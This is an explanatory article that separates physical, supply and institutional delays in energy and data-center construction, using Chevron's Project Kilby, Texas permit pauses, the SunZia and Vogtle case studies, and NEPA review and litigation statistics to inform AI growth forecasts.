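# Physical and Institutional Delays in Building: What AI Growth Scenarios Assume About Permits, Grid Connections and Rules

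## What is the difference between a physical delay and an institutional one?

Power plants, factories, data centers and transmission lines take years to complete, but builders spend only part of that time building. They spend the rest waiting for machines that few factories make, and for permits, official reviews, places in administrative queues and the outcome of lawsuits. The division matters to forecasts about artificial intelligence because, in many scenarios of life after advanced AI, power plants and factories are built far faster than they are now. Better engineering would shorten some of these waits, but others would end only when a government makes a decision.

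Project Kilby, a gas-fired plant that the oil company Chevron plans to build in the West Texas desert, faces nearly all of these waits. It would supply a Microsoft data center directly instead of selling power to the public grid. In January 2025 Chevron and its partners had reserved seven large turbines from the manufacturer GE Vernova, but had named only three broad regions of the country as possible locations. Chevron (2025) aimed to deliver its first power by the end of 2027. A Chevron subsidiary applied for an air permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's environmental regulator, on October 17, 2025, according to TCEQ's *Notice of Receipt of Application and Intent to Obtain Air Permit*. The project got a 20-year contract with Microsoft in June 2026 for 2.67 gigawatts (GW), roughly what two million homes use. By then Chevron (2026) expected first power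 in 2028 and its own final investment decision by the end of 2026. In mid-November the plant still had no air permit. TCEQ's commissioners had put it on their agenda for December 16, according to *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, a newsletter from Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects.

### Three kinds of delay

A delay is institutional if it would vanish were the responsible authority to say yes today. A rule, a review, an administrative queue or a court imposes it, and an authority could decide to shorten it. A supply delay is one that would remain after approval but that more factories or more trained people would shorten. The remaining delays are physical, and no change of rule could remove them with present technology. Concrete has to cure, a 300-ton machine has to travel, and engineers have to start a turbine, load it and watch it before anyone relies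 on it.

| A gas-powered data center waits for | Would a yes today end the wait? | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Yes | Institutional |
| Environmental review | Yes | Institutional |
| Grid study | It would end the study, but not an overload that the study would have found | Institutional, around a physical question |
| Turbines and transformers | No; more manufacturing capacity would shorten it | Supply |
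| Electricians | Mostly not; training takes time | Supply |
| Construction | No | Physical, plus supply where crews are short |
| Testing | No | Physical |
| Land | Only where an authority owns or zones it | Usually a private bargain |

In the autumn of 2026, Texas ran something close to an experiment on the first row. On September 21, Governor Greg Abbott told TCEQ by letter to stop approving permits for data center projects. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that his office wrote to the agency on Friday, November 13, to say the condition for restarting had been met, and the agency resumed permitting. Within about a week it had approved about 5 GW of new on-site gas plants, by the count in Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Letters from the governor's office had started and ended the wait,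 while turbines had become no easier to make and their exhaust no less harmful.

The same episode shows that a permit doesn't guarantee construction. Texas had by then permitted about 24 GW of on-site gas for data centers, but Cleanview found only about 3 GW of it operating or under construction. The rest lacked a customer or a developer ready to proceed. These commercial delays fall outside the three kinds of delay, and forecasts based on permit counts will overestimate how many power plants get built.

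### Permits, reviews, queues and waivers

A permit is an official authorization that a project legally needs in order to go ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* (2026) notes that "permitting" has no universal definition in the United States. Dozens of federal statutes let agencies issue licenses, approvals and findings, and a project may need several of these as well as state and local approvals.

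An environmental review is a study of consequences, and finishing one does not grant a permit. The main American law on the subject, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before they take them. Issuing a federal permit often counts as such an action. NEPA has three levels of review:

- A categorical exclusion takes a class of actions out of detailed study, so that the agency prepares neither of the two documents below.
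- An environmental assessment is the usual course when the agency expects to find no significant impact, or does not know how significant the effects will be.
- An environmental impact statement (EIS) is the fullest form. The law requires it where significant effects are reasonably foreseeable, and it must analyze alternatives to the project as well.

Kilby's air permit comes from a state agency, so that permit alone does not trigger NEPA. NEPA could apply if the project needed a federal authorization.

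An interconnection queue is the list of projects waiting for a grid operator to study and approve their connection. American queues hold 2,061 GW of proposed power plants and storage, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures that the American Public Power Association reported in July 2026. Most of that capacity will probably never be built. Of the capacity that entered the queues between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and developers had withdrawn 75%.

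A waiver is a legal act that removes or suspends a requirement for a project or a class of projects. Abbott's notice of November 13 was not a waiver, because it returned applicants to the ordinary procedure instead of letting them build without it.

### Where the test gives a divided answer

A grid study is a procedure, and a grid operator could end it immediately by approving the connection without one. But engineers use the study to find out whether the wires and transformers nearby can carry the new load safely. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes planners working out which upgrades a new connection would need, such as new transmission lines or larger transformers. Skipping the study would not provide those upgrades. The time a project spends in line behind others is therefore institutional delay, while the time it takes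 to make and install the equipment the study calls for is supply and physical delay. A forecaster who treats the whole connection process as bureaucracy will overestimate how much time a waiver would save.

Developers can also avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating power on site, though this usually costs more than connecting. A Chevron executive told Blum (2026), in *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil*, that Kilby will run without the grid and may join it later, with no urgency. Saxena (2026) reports in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* that at Abilene, also in Texas, the infrastructure company Crusoe built a 300-megawatt gas plant to supplement its limited utility supply while it waits for more. According to Newsroom America, developers had announced more than 100 such plants in the United States by October 2026, with over 115 GW of planned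 capacity, but only a small fraction were operating or under construction. Generating on site also replaces one set of institutional delays with another, because a data center with its own power station needs an air permit that a data center on the grid might not.

Kearney (2025), in *Chevron advances plans to develop US data centers with power generation*, reported that some companies were waiting five years for large turbines. A governor cannot create turbines by decree, but most of that wait is time in line at a full factory rather than time spent making the turbine. Elon Musk said in August 2026 that the limiting step was casting the blades and vanes, and that SpaceX could bring turbines online up to 18 months sooner by casting its own (quoted in Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI*, 2026). Musk has an interest in the claim, and there are no castings yet to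 judge it by, but he is right that relieving a supply delay requires more output. Much of the money now going into the problem does not increase output. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reportedly paid about $3.4 billion to take over another company's commitments for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators, which changed who gets the generators first without adding to the world's stock.

Public opposition is harder to classify as physical or institutional. It reaches a project through rules, such as those that allow a comment period, a hearing request or a lawsuit. Repealing a rule closes that channel but doesn't remove the opposition. Abbott's pauses came after a year in which Texans of both parties had fought data centers over water, pollution and the reliability of the grid. On November 3 he lost his office to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to hold approvals until the legislature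 passed new laws. When his administration then hurried to issue permits before her inauguration in January, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen thought the push would strengthen demands that she take a firm stand, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*. Hinojosa has said that she cannot stop data centers that already hold their permits, but for projects still waiting, the state could go from granting approvals in November to withholding them within weeks.

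Perhaps the quickest way to tell a physical delay from an institutional one is that a company can ignore an institutional delay and risk a fine or a court order, but it cannot ignore the time concrete takes to set. Some builders do not wait for permits. Cleanview's satellite images showed SpaceX installing temporary turbines near Brownsville before its permit arrived. Inside Climate News' *Georgia’s First ‘Pop-Up’ Power Plant for Data Centers Faces Scrutiny* recounts how a resident driving past a data center in Covington, Georgia, saw six of 33 planned gas engines already in place without the required air permit.

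### What the waiting is for

Calling a delay "institutional" identifies its source without judging whether the delay is worthwhile. According to the applicant's figures in TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, Kilby would emit about 886 tons of nitrogen oxides, 605 tons of fine particles and 11.5 million tons of carbon dioxide each year. During the permit procedure, someone other than the applicant checks those figures and the catalysts meant to limit emissions before the plant is built. TCEQ first checks that the application is complete, which took a week in Kilby's case. Its staff then review the engineering and may draft a permit. The public then comments, the agency responds, and people whom the emissions may affect can request a formal hearing, known as a contested case.

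Omaira Garcia, who lives about 500 yards from the gas plant at the Abilene data center, told Floodlight (2026) that nobody informed her of the project until well after construction had begun, and that she was given no time to work out how it would affect her. Notice and comment periods exist to give residents that time, which developers count as delay.

But the protection is narrower than the length of the wait might suggest. A contested case on an air permit in Texas cannot consider noise, traffic, zoning or property values. A longer wait also doesn't always lead to a closer review. The stated reason for the autumn pause was the grid operator's pending findings on how data centers affect communities, but permits resumed about four weeks before those findings were due on December 10.

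The same regulator approved 206 gas generators for a site outside San Antonio in 22 days, according to Baddour in *Country's Largest Air Pollution Permit Issued to Power Plant for Data Centers*. Kilby is about five times as large, needs three permits at once and has drawn requests for hearings, so its 14 months do not prove that time was wasted. But nothing in chemistry or engineering requires the process to take that long.

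### Which delays move the finish date

A long delay to one step may not delay the whole project. The critical path, which is the longest chain of dependent steps, sets the finish date. Slack is how long a step can slip without moving that date.

Suppose a developer orders a turbine and applies for a permit on the same day. The permit takes 14 months, as Kilby's will have if the commissioners approve it in December. Foundations, pipes and wiring can start only then, and take another 18 months (an invented figure), so the site is ready in month 32. If the turbine takes five years to arrive, the site stands idle for 28 months. The permit therefore has 28 months of slack, and abolishing it would not get the plant finished any sooner.

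If the turbine instead arrives in month 20, the permit and the site work become the critical path, and each month of permitting delays the project by a month. Shortening that path helps only until another becomes the longest. If a reform cuts the permit from 14 months to one, the site is ready in month 19 but the turbine still arrives in month 20, so the project saves only 12 of the 13 months removed from permitting.

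Chevron seems to have reserved its turbines early to get into the second situation. Kearney reported that Chevron's turbines were due in 2026, while other buyers faced years of waiting. It is hard to tell from outside whether the air permit is now holding Kilby back, because Chevron found its customer only in June 2026 and did not plan to commit its money before the end of the year.

In forecasts of very fast growth after advanced AI, a build-out may depend on two separate events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to an engineering advance that halves construction time, and a 50% chance to governments waiving the reviews that would otherwise use up the time saved. If the two are independent, a scenario that needs both has a 30% chance. They are probably not independent. Very capable AI might make governments more eager to clear the way, or might frighten voters into demanding the opposite,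 and it is unclear which effect would be larger. Either event can also happen without the other. Robots that could build a plant in a month would still have to wait for a permit that takes 14 months, and a company that got its permit overnight could still be years from receiving its turbine. Evidence about one event is weak evidence about the other. Between August and November 2026, Texas froze grid connections for data centers, froze their air permits, elected a governor who had promised to keep approvals paused, and then released the permits before she took office. Nobody could have predicted that sequence from measurements of progress in AI or robotics.

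## How can a project's timeline be divided into physical and institutional parts?

Adding up the time taken by every stage that an authority imposed on a project nearly always overstates institutional delay, because stages overlap and only those on the critical path set the finish date. Engineers have planned around critical paths since the 1950s. According to McShane (2026), in *Algorithm for identifying and Prioritizing non critical path delays*, a group at the chemical company DuPont began work in late 1956 on using the computers then becoming available to plan large construction projects.

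### Why stage durations do not add up

A hypothetical gas plant needs a permit, which takes two years, and a turbine, which takes one. The developer starts on both at once. Construction begins when both have arrived and takes 1.5 years, so the plant is ready after 3.5 years. The grid connection takes five years from the same start date, so the plant can't sell power until year 5. The four stages add up to 9.5 years, and the permit and the grid wait make up seven of them. But waiving both couldn't save seven years, because the whole project takes only five.

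| Change | Plant ready (year) | Grid ready (year) | Project finishes (year) | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Waive the permit | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Remove the grid wait | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Do both | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Waiving the permit alone saves no time, because the permit has 1.5 years of slack. Without the grid wait, the same waiver saves a year. How much time the waiver saves therefore depends on which other delays the authorities have already removed.

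One way to settle on a figure is to average over every possible order of removal. Gonçalves-Dosantos, García-Jurado and Costa (2024), in *Sharing delay costs in stochastic projects*, use this rule, the Shapley value, to divide the cost of a late project among its tasks. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for sharing out the gains when several parties cooperate. Applied to waivers, let v(S) be the years saved by removing a set S of delays, and let n be the number of delays that someone could remove. The share of delay i is then

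share of i = sum, over every set S that leaves out i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The factorials give the fraction of all orders in which exactly the delays in S are removed before i. With two delays there are two orders. Removing the permit delay saves no time if it is removed first and one year if it is removed second, so its share is 0.5 years. Removing the grid wait saves 1.5 years if it is removed first and 2.5 if it is removed second, so its share is 2.0 years. The two shares add up to the 2.5 years that removing both would save, which is half the project's length. Adding up the stages instead would give an institutional share of 74%.

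The 0.5 assigned to the permit is an accounting result, not a forecast. If a governor waived the permit but left the grid connection unchanged, the project would finish no sooner. Predicting the effect of a particular waiver requires recalculating the finish date with that waiver in place.

If the turbine takes four years instead of one, the plant is ready in year 5.5, after the grid connection, and the turbine determines that date. Waiving the permit, removing the grid wait, or doing both would then save no time. A new factory that cut turbine delivery back to one year would save only half a year by itself, because the project would still have to wait until year 5 for the grid connection. The factory and the two waivers together would save three years. A forecaster who estimated the savings from the factory and the waivers separately, then added them, would predict a saving of only half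 a year. For very fast build-outs after advanced AI, this interaction between physical and institutional delays probably matters more than any single estimate of permit delays.

Task durations are also uncertain, and that uncertainty changes how much of a delay is attributed to each task. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues consider a project of five tasks, one of which has no upper limit on its duration. In one run, that task takes three units of time against an expected two, yet its share of the delay under the rule is negative because it could have taken much longer. Over 1,000 simulated runs that all finished late, the same task accounts for 0.94 of an average delay of 1.31. A review that might end in a lawsuit is somewhat similar. It can add no time to a particular project and still cause most of the delay across many projects. However, the calculation assumes that task durations are independent,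 and on a contested project the permit and the grid connection may well run late together.

Construction lawyers argue over the same problem when a building is late and someone has to pay. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025) counts six recognized methods of delay analysis in the Society of Construction Law's guidance and notes that critics dispute the methods' underlying logic. Mastrandrea, in *Apportionment in the Evaluation of Construction Delays*, suggests that tribunals can in suitable cases divide responsibility among the delays. Outsiders working from press releases should expect wide margins of error, since even specialists with a project's full schedule can't agree on a method.

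### What kinds of evidence are available

Every duration in the example was known, but for a real project someone has to estimate what would have happened without the rule. There are four common ways to do this.

The easiest method is to collect dates from official documents, such as when the developer applied, when the agency decided and when construction began. National statistics on environmental reviews and grid queues mostly use this method. Its main weakness is survivorship bias, because canceled projects have no finish date and so drop out of any average of finished ones. If projects are canceled because of difficult permits or trouble on site, the remaining projects make that stage look quicker or easier than it was.

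Comparing projects before and after a rule changes gets closer to cause and effect, but developers adapt to a rule while it is in force. A developer who doubts that a permit will be granted may refuse to pay for a turbine until it is. In the example above, ignoring the grid, ordering the turbine late moves the plant's ready date from 3.5 years to 4.5. Abolishing the permit would then save two years instead of one, although a list of dated stages would still count the year spent waiting for the turbine as supply delay. The error can also go the other way. A developer facing years of review has little reason to hurry the detailed design or the purchase of land, so those tasks expand to fill the time. When the review is abolished, the first projects afterwards may speed up only a little, because their other work was planned around the old wait.

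Rules also rarely change while everything else stays the same. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, found that the amount of steel and concrete that workers installed per hour on American nuclear sites dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980. New safety requirements followed the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, but public opinion was changing too, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole drop to the new requirements. Emergency suspensions of review are closer to a controlled experiment, although governments choose which projects get them.

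Matching similar projects in different countries avoids the problem of timing but introduces differences in design and experience. A country that builds reactors continuously, for example, has practiced crews and suppliers as well as different rules. The last of the four methods, breaking down an engineering budget, often has the most detailed data, but the data are in money and have to be converted into time.

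### Two projects that took almost 18 years

SunZia is a 550-mile transmission line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, much of it bound for California. Vogtle 3 and 4 are two nuclear reactors in Georgia. Each project took a little under 18 years from its first federal application to full operation, but that time was divided very differently among the stages of each project.

| | SunZia | Vogtle 3 and 4 |
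|---|---|---|
| First federal application | September 2008 | August 2006 |
| Main federal go-ahead | May 2023 | February 2012 |
| Full operation | June 2026 | April 2024 |
| Time before the go-ahead | 14 years 8 months | 5 years 6 months |
| Time after the go-ahead | 3 years 1 month | 12 years 2 months |

### SunZia: most of the time before construction

SunZia needed federal approval because 183 miles of its original 515-mile route crossed land managed by the Bureau of Land Management. According to the bureau's *Record of Decision for the SunZia Southwest Transmission Project* (2015), the developer applied on September 11, 2008. The draft environmental impact statement came out in May 2012 and the final one in June 2013, and the approval followed in January 2015.

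A dispute inside the federal government took up most of the last 19 months of that review. The Defense Department objected that the line would interfere with operations near White Sands Missile Range, and the two sides settled on burying about five miles of it. *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich’s Work to Deliver on the Promise*, published by Heinrich's office, adds that the department had conditionally accepted the route in 2011 and reversed itself after the draft study appeared. Heinrich campaigned for the line, so this account is not neutral, but the bureau's record confirms the objection. A decision could have ended this wait at any time, though low-flying test missiles and overhead cables conflict physically, and someone had to work out how to keep them apart.

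Federal approval was not enough to get the line built. The plan at that stage was to start construction in 2018 and have a first line operating in 2021, according to MMR Group's page *SunZia Receives Arizona Regulatory Approval Renewable Energy Development Responds*. In September 2018, New Mexico's regulators voted unanimously against the route, finding that the application lacked the information they needed to judge its environmental impact, as KJZZ's *New Mexico Regulators Reject Plans For $2B Power Lines* (2018) reported. That delay is institutional by the test of whether approval would have ended it, but a better application might have avoided it.

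The developer went back to the bureau in March 2020 to change the route, and a second full review ran until May 2023. The Bureau of Land Management's *Record of Decision, SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Right-of-Way Amendment* (2023) lists several reasons for the change. The military still had concerns about the missile range. The developer had also struggled to get rights to cross private land, wanted to avoid the cost of burying cable, and had refined its design to make the line easier to build. The law required the second review once the route changed, but it was only one of the reasons for the change.

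During that review, in July 2022, the developer notified the regional grid organization that it had switched the line to direct current, which required new studies of how much power the line could safely carry. The organization accepted the new rating on May 22, 2023, according to SunZia Transmission's *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Annual Progress Report* (2026). That was six days after the federal approval. The dates fit two explanations. The rating may have been a second critical path, in which case a faster federal review would have saved little time. Or the developer may have timed the rating to match a federal decision it expected, and would have started the rating process sooner if the decision had been due sooner.

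A lawsuit overlapped with construction. Arizona had approved the line in 2016, and opponents went to court. The state approved an amended version in November 2022 (Arizona Corporation Commission, 2022), and that approval was also challenged in court. The state's court of appeals upheld it on June 13, 2024 (Culp, 2024, *Arizona Court of Appeals Rules in Favor of ACC*), when crews had already been at work for nine months. Adding up the stages would count the second lawsuit as delay, although it did not stop the work.

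Construction began in September 2023, and Pattern Energy's *SunZia comes online, transforming power delivery in the United States* (2026) declared the project fully operational on June 18, 2026, "on time and on budget." Inside Climate News' *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Receives Final Federal Approval* had reported in 2023 that the line should be complete in the first half of 2026, so it was on time by that schedule, though five years late by the older plan.

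SunZia's two federal reviews took about 9.5 of the 15 years before construction. A federal waiver in 2008 would not necessarily have brought the line forward by 9.5 years, because two states would still have had to approve the route and the developer would still have needed land and customers for the power. *Largest wind farm in the United States slated to begin commercial operations* (Hodge, 2026) describes almost two decades of "permitting and planning," which includes planning work that a waiver would not have eliminated. Most of SunZia's delay was institutional, but the dates alone are not enough to determine whether that part lasted eight years or thirteen.

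### Vogtle: most of the time after the license

The operator of Vogtle applied for early site permits in August 2006 (S&P Global, 2024). In 2008 it applied for a combined license to build and run the reactors and signed a construction contract (American Nuclear Society, *A series of firsts delivers new Plant Vogtle units*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, certified the reactor design, Westinghouse's AP1000, in December 2011. It issued the licenses on February 10, 2012 (NRC, *Issued Combined Licenses and Limited Work Authorizations for Vogtle*). Unit 3 started commercial operation on July 31, 2023 (NucNet), and Unit 4 followed nine months later.

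If the NRC had approved everything on the day the first application arrived, the project would have saved at most 5.5 of its nearly 18 years. The actual saving would have been smaller, because the company had no construction contract until 2008. If construction had started earlier, crews might also have had a less complete design to work from, and incomplete designs are one suspected cause of overruns on nuclear projects.

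Eash-Gates and colleagues compared work rates at Vogtle and at VC Summer, a sister project in South Carolina, with the rates the industry assumes in its cost estimates. Workers installed steel three to four times more slowly than the estimates assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. The AP1000 uses large prefabricated modules that were supposed to save labor on site, but skill gaps and the extra checks the modules needed may have offset the savings. Westinghouse, which designed the reactor, went bankrupt in 2017.

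The 12 years after the license still cannot all be called physical, because the regulator remained involved. Unit 4 could not load fuel until the NRC had found that the reactor conformed to its license, as POWER's *Vogtle Unit 3 Enters Commercial Operation* explains. Much of the time was also lost to bad management and slow work by a first-time builder, rather than spent on permits or unavoidable physical work. A waiver would not have removed that delay, but better engineering and more practice might have.

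A history that includes only completed projects has survivorship bias. VC Summer's owners abandoned its two AP1000 reactors in 2017 after spending $9 billion, so an average over completed AP1000 projects in the United States includes only Vogtle and leaves out the project that went worse.

Vogtle is usually compared with South Korean plants. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that South Korea, Japan and China have all built reactors in less than the global median time since 1990, which is good evidence that Vogtle's 12 years were far above what present technology requires. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of American rules, because Vogtle was also the first new nuclear construction project completed in the United States in more than 30 years, and it used a reactor design that no American company had ordered before. Shorter schedules in Asia have coincided with one engineering company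 leading successive projects. A Korean plant therefore differs from Vogtle in its regulator, its design and its builders' experience, and comparing total construction times can't separate their effects. Costs are even harder to compare, because independently checked figures from these countries are mostly missing.

### Why a cost breakdown is not a time breakdown

Eash-Gates and colleagues probably have the most careful numbers on why American reactors became so expensive. They began with the construction costs of 107 US plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design didn't help, as three of the four standard designs the industry had built in quantity were cheapest the first time.

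They then used 61 cost accounts for a standard Westinghouse plant, covering everything from the reactor to payroll taxes, to calculate how much each added to the rise in cost between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs made up 72% of the rise. These are the costs of supporting the work, such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and testing, as opposed to the materials, labor and equipment that go into the plant itself. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites a study by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency of cost estimates from 2010 to 2020, in which indirect costs were again the main source of overruns and labor made up 80% of them.

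Regulation surely caused some of the 72%. The government database behind the figures attributes this part to many new safety rules, designs that kept changing to meet them, and the rework that followed. But indirect costs also include the cost of ordinary disorganization, so the 72% can't all be attributed to regulation. Interviews from the period suggest that craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor management and workflow. They waited for tools and materials, or for another crew to get out of the way.

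To estimate the effect of safety rules more closely, the researchers modeled one structure in detail, the steel and concrete containment building around the reactor. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with the work. They based this figure on their own judgment, drawing on patents, journal articles and regulatory history, and they say that safety concerns probably influenced the other causes too. The building's direct costs were only 3 to 4% of the total cost of a plant. So the 30% is a reasonable estimate for one building, but not for the whole American nuclear industry.

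None of these percentages is a share of time. The study uses "overnight" costs, which exclude interest as though the plant were built in a single night. Interest was about 65% of the total cost for plants begun in the mid-1970s, up from about 35% for those begun a decade earlier, so the measure omits much of the cost of delay. A review can delay a project for two years and cost little more than a few salaries and paperwork. Doubling the number of electricians can raise the wage bill without changing the finish date if the electrical work had slack in its schedule. Cost and construction time tend to rise together, which makes their causes harder to separate. For example, a site supervisor draws a salary for as long as the site is open, and the accounts record it as the same indirect cost whether the crews are waiting for an inspector, a late module or a bankrupt contractor.

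## How long do environmental review and lawsuits take?

The US government publishes the dates of federal environmental reviews, so their length can be measured directly. The typical full review finished in 2024 took 2.2 years, about half the often-quoted 4.5 years. Most projects never face a lawsuit, but lawsuits that reach an appeals court end, on average, about four years after the review came out. In December 2026 a new federal law cut the time opponents have to sue and largely ended the courts' power to stop a project over a faulty review.

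### From notice of intent to record of decision

A full review starts when an agency publishes a notice of intent to prepare an environmental impact statement (EIS). During scoping, the agency asks other agencies, tribes and the public which effects and alternatives it should study. It then writes a draft, takes comments for at least 45 days, publishes a final statement and waits at least 30 days before issuing a record of decision, which announces what it has chosen to do. The House Natural Resources Committee (2024) gave this as the usual sequence, but the comment period and the 30-day wait now have less legal force. Both came from regulations of the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA. CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized their repeal in January, and agencies now follow their own procedures.

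NEPA review is separate from the permits it informs. A wind farm on federal land might need a right-of-way from the Bureau of Land Management, a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill wetlands, and an opinion from the Fish and Wildlife Service on endangered species. Each has its own legal test, and a project that fails can be refused. NEPA has no such test, so an agency that has properly studied a project's harms may still approve it. Repealing NEPA would leave the permits in place, and because agencies often work on them during the review, the last one might not arrive much sooner.

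A finished review doesn't guarantee a decision. Agencies published 1,903 final statements between 2010 and 2024, according to CEQ's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). By the end of November 2024, 135 of them had no signed record of decision, although some of those statements were only just published.

### Why 4.5 years overstates the typical review

The 4.5-year figure is genuine but old. CEQ (2020) calculated it as the mean time from notice of intent to record of decision for 1,276 reviews with final statements from 2010 to 2018. The median for the same reviews was 3.5 years. The mean is a year higher because a few reviews take much longer than the rest. If four reviews take two years each and a fifth takes 14, the mean is 4.4 years but the median is two. Real reviews are similarly skewed. Between 2010 and 2024, agencies finished 542 statements that had taken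 two years or less and 15 that had taken between 13 and 14 years.

Reviews have also become faster. The median time to a record of decision fell to 2.5 years for 2021 to 2024. CEQ now prefers to measure to the final statement, which gives a median of 2.4 years for the same period.

| Year of final statement | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median years from notice of intent | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
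| Share finished within two years | 24% | 30% | 39% | 41% | 33% | 41% |

CEQ gives mean times only for longer periods. The mean time to a record of decision was 3.8 years for 2021 to 2024, so it fell less than the median did, and some reviews are still very slow. Older, higher figures also still appear in public debate. In December 2025, AP's *House backs bill to speed permitting reviews* (2025) cited a study that put reviews at nearly five years.

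The median better describes a typical project's wait, but forecasting the total waiting time of many projects requires the mean. *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026), from CATF, an environmental group that promotes low-carbon technology, found that larger solar projects were more likely to get the more thorough levels of review. The average wait may therefore be longer when projects are weighted by capacity.

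CEQ estimates that agencies handle about 99% of their environmental analyses through environmental assessments or categorical exclusions rather than full environmental impact statements. CATF found that categorical exclusions alone covered 91% of energy-related actions. Assessments are shorter but not always quick. Those that the Department of Transportation began and finished between 2021 and 2023 took 9.6 months on average. But 13 of 19 solar projects that went through an assessment needed more than a year, according to Resources' *Delays to wind and solar energy projects*.

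The official figures also leave out time before the notice of intent and after the final statement. Agencies often do much of the work before they publish the notice, as Mondaq's *Another Big Week For NEPA* (2025) points out, so the median can fall without anyone getting an earlier decision. The 19 months that SunZia waited between its final statement and its approval would not count. The data exclude canceled reviews and include a slow review only in the year it ends. They also include pauses, even those that a developer requested.

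### How often opponents sue, and for how long

The risk of a lawsuit depends heavily on the type of project. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) covers 355 projects that completed a federal environmental study between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued before construction over 28% of the projects that needed an environmental impact statement, and 89% of those cases included a claim under NEPA. The litigation rate was 31% for transmission lines, 38% for wind farms, 50% for pipelines and nearly two-thirds for solar projects.

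*Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, a study by researchers at the economics think tank Resources for the Future, found a different pattern. It covers wind and solar projects above 20 megawatts that completed review between 2009 and 2023. Opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects with an EIS and half of the wind projects. The two studies differ in the years they cover and in how their projects were chosen. With only 355 projects spread over many types, a few more lawsuits could also change the rate for any one type by several percentage points, so those rates are uncertain.

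Both sets of rates are much higher than the one defenders of NEPA often cite. Ruple and Race, in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, reviewed 13 years of federal data covering 1,499 court opinions and found that only one in 450 NEPA decisions went to court. Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting pro NEPA studies* replies that the 450 are mostly categorical exclusions, which almost nobody challenges. The rates are more compatible than either side's use of them implies. Of 10,000 federal decisions, about 100 would need an EIS and opponents would sue over about 22. If all 22 suits concerned an EIS, the rate for those projects would be 22%, not far from Bennon and Wilson's 28%. The higher rate is the relevant one for large power plants and transmission lines.

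The best-known figure for the length of lawsuits is 4.2 years, the average time from the publication of a review to the end of the appeal. It comes from *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, a report by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that campaigns for faster permitting. *Understanding NEPA Litigation* covers 387 cases in the federal appeals courts from 2013 to 2022, or about 39 a year. Agencies won about 80% of them. The institute concluded that NEPA litigation "overwhelmingly functions as a form of delay" (quoted in The Smokey Wire's *The Breakthrough Institute NEPA Litigation Report*, 2024).

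Legal Planet, an environmental law blog, called the study's reliance on appeals its "fatal weakness." The sample leaves out suits that settle or end in district court without an appeal, which are likely to be shorter. The 4.2 years also include the time before anyone sued. The institute then widened its sample to more than 1,400 cases in district and appeals courts for *The Procedural Hangover*, and the median infrastructure project in it spent 19 months in legal proceedings. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) judged the new report better but objected that its policy recommendations ignored limitations acknowledged in the report. The 19-month figure is more useful for a forecast, because the 4.2 years cover only cases that were appealed.

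If 28% of projects with an EIS face a suit and each suit lasts 19 months, lawsuits average about five months per project, compared with 26 months for the typical statement. For solar projects, at Bennon and Wilson's rate, the average would be about a year. The calculation is rough because it combines two datasets and treats a median as a mean. It also assumes that work stops during the suit, which is often untrue. SunZia's crews kept building through their lawsuit, and courts rarely halted projects on NEPA grounds alone even before the new law, according to Cox, Castle & Nicholson's *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026). The firm, which advises developers, sees more harm to financing, since lenders hesitate while a court could still cancel the approval. That hesitation can delay a project even if no judge has halted it.

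### Does fear of lawsuits lengthen every review?

Critics of NEPA argue that court statistics miss most of the harm, because agencies write very long reviews to protect themselves against possible lawsuits, and this delays even projects that nobody sues over. Ruple and Race found that the longer an agency had spent preparing a statement, the less likely anyone was to challenge it, which fits this argument. If the critics are right, the agencies' 80% win rate partly reflects the time they spend on defensive work.

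But an agency might also spend extra months negotiating with a project's opponents and changing the design until they no longer want to sue. This would produce the same correlation, but the extra time would have prevented lawsuits. The win rate is ambiguous too, since agencies would also win often if most of the suits were weak.

Defenders of NEPA blame delays more on thin staffing, unstable funding and developers who submit incomplete applications or change their plans. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that supports strong regulation, says that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay. CEQ lists funding, public controversy and changes to the proposed project among the reasons a review can run long or stop. But agencies haven't consistently recorded when reviews were paused, so the official data can't be used to work out how many months each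 cause adds.

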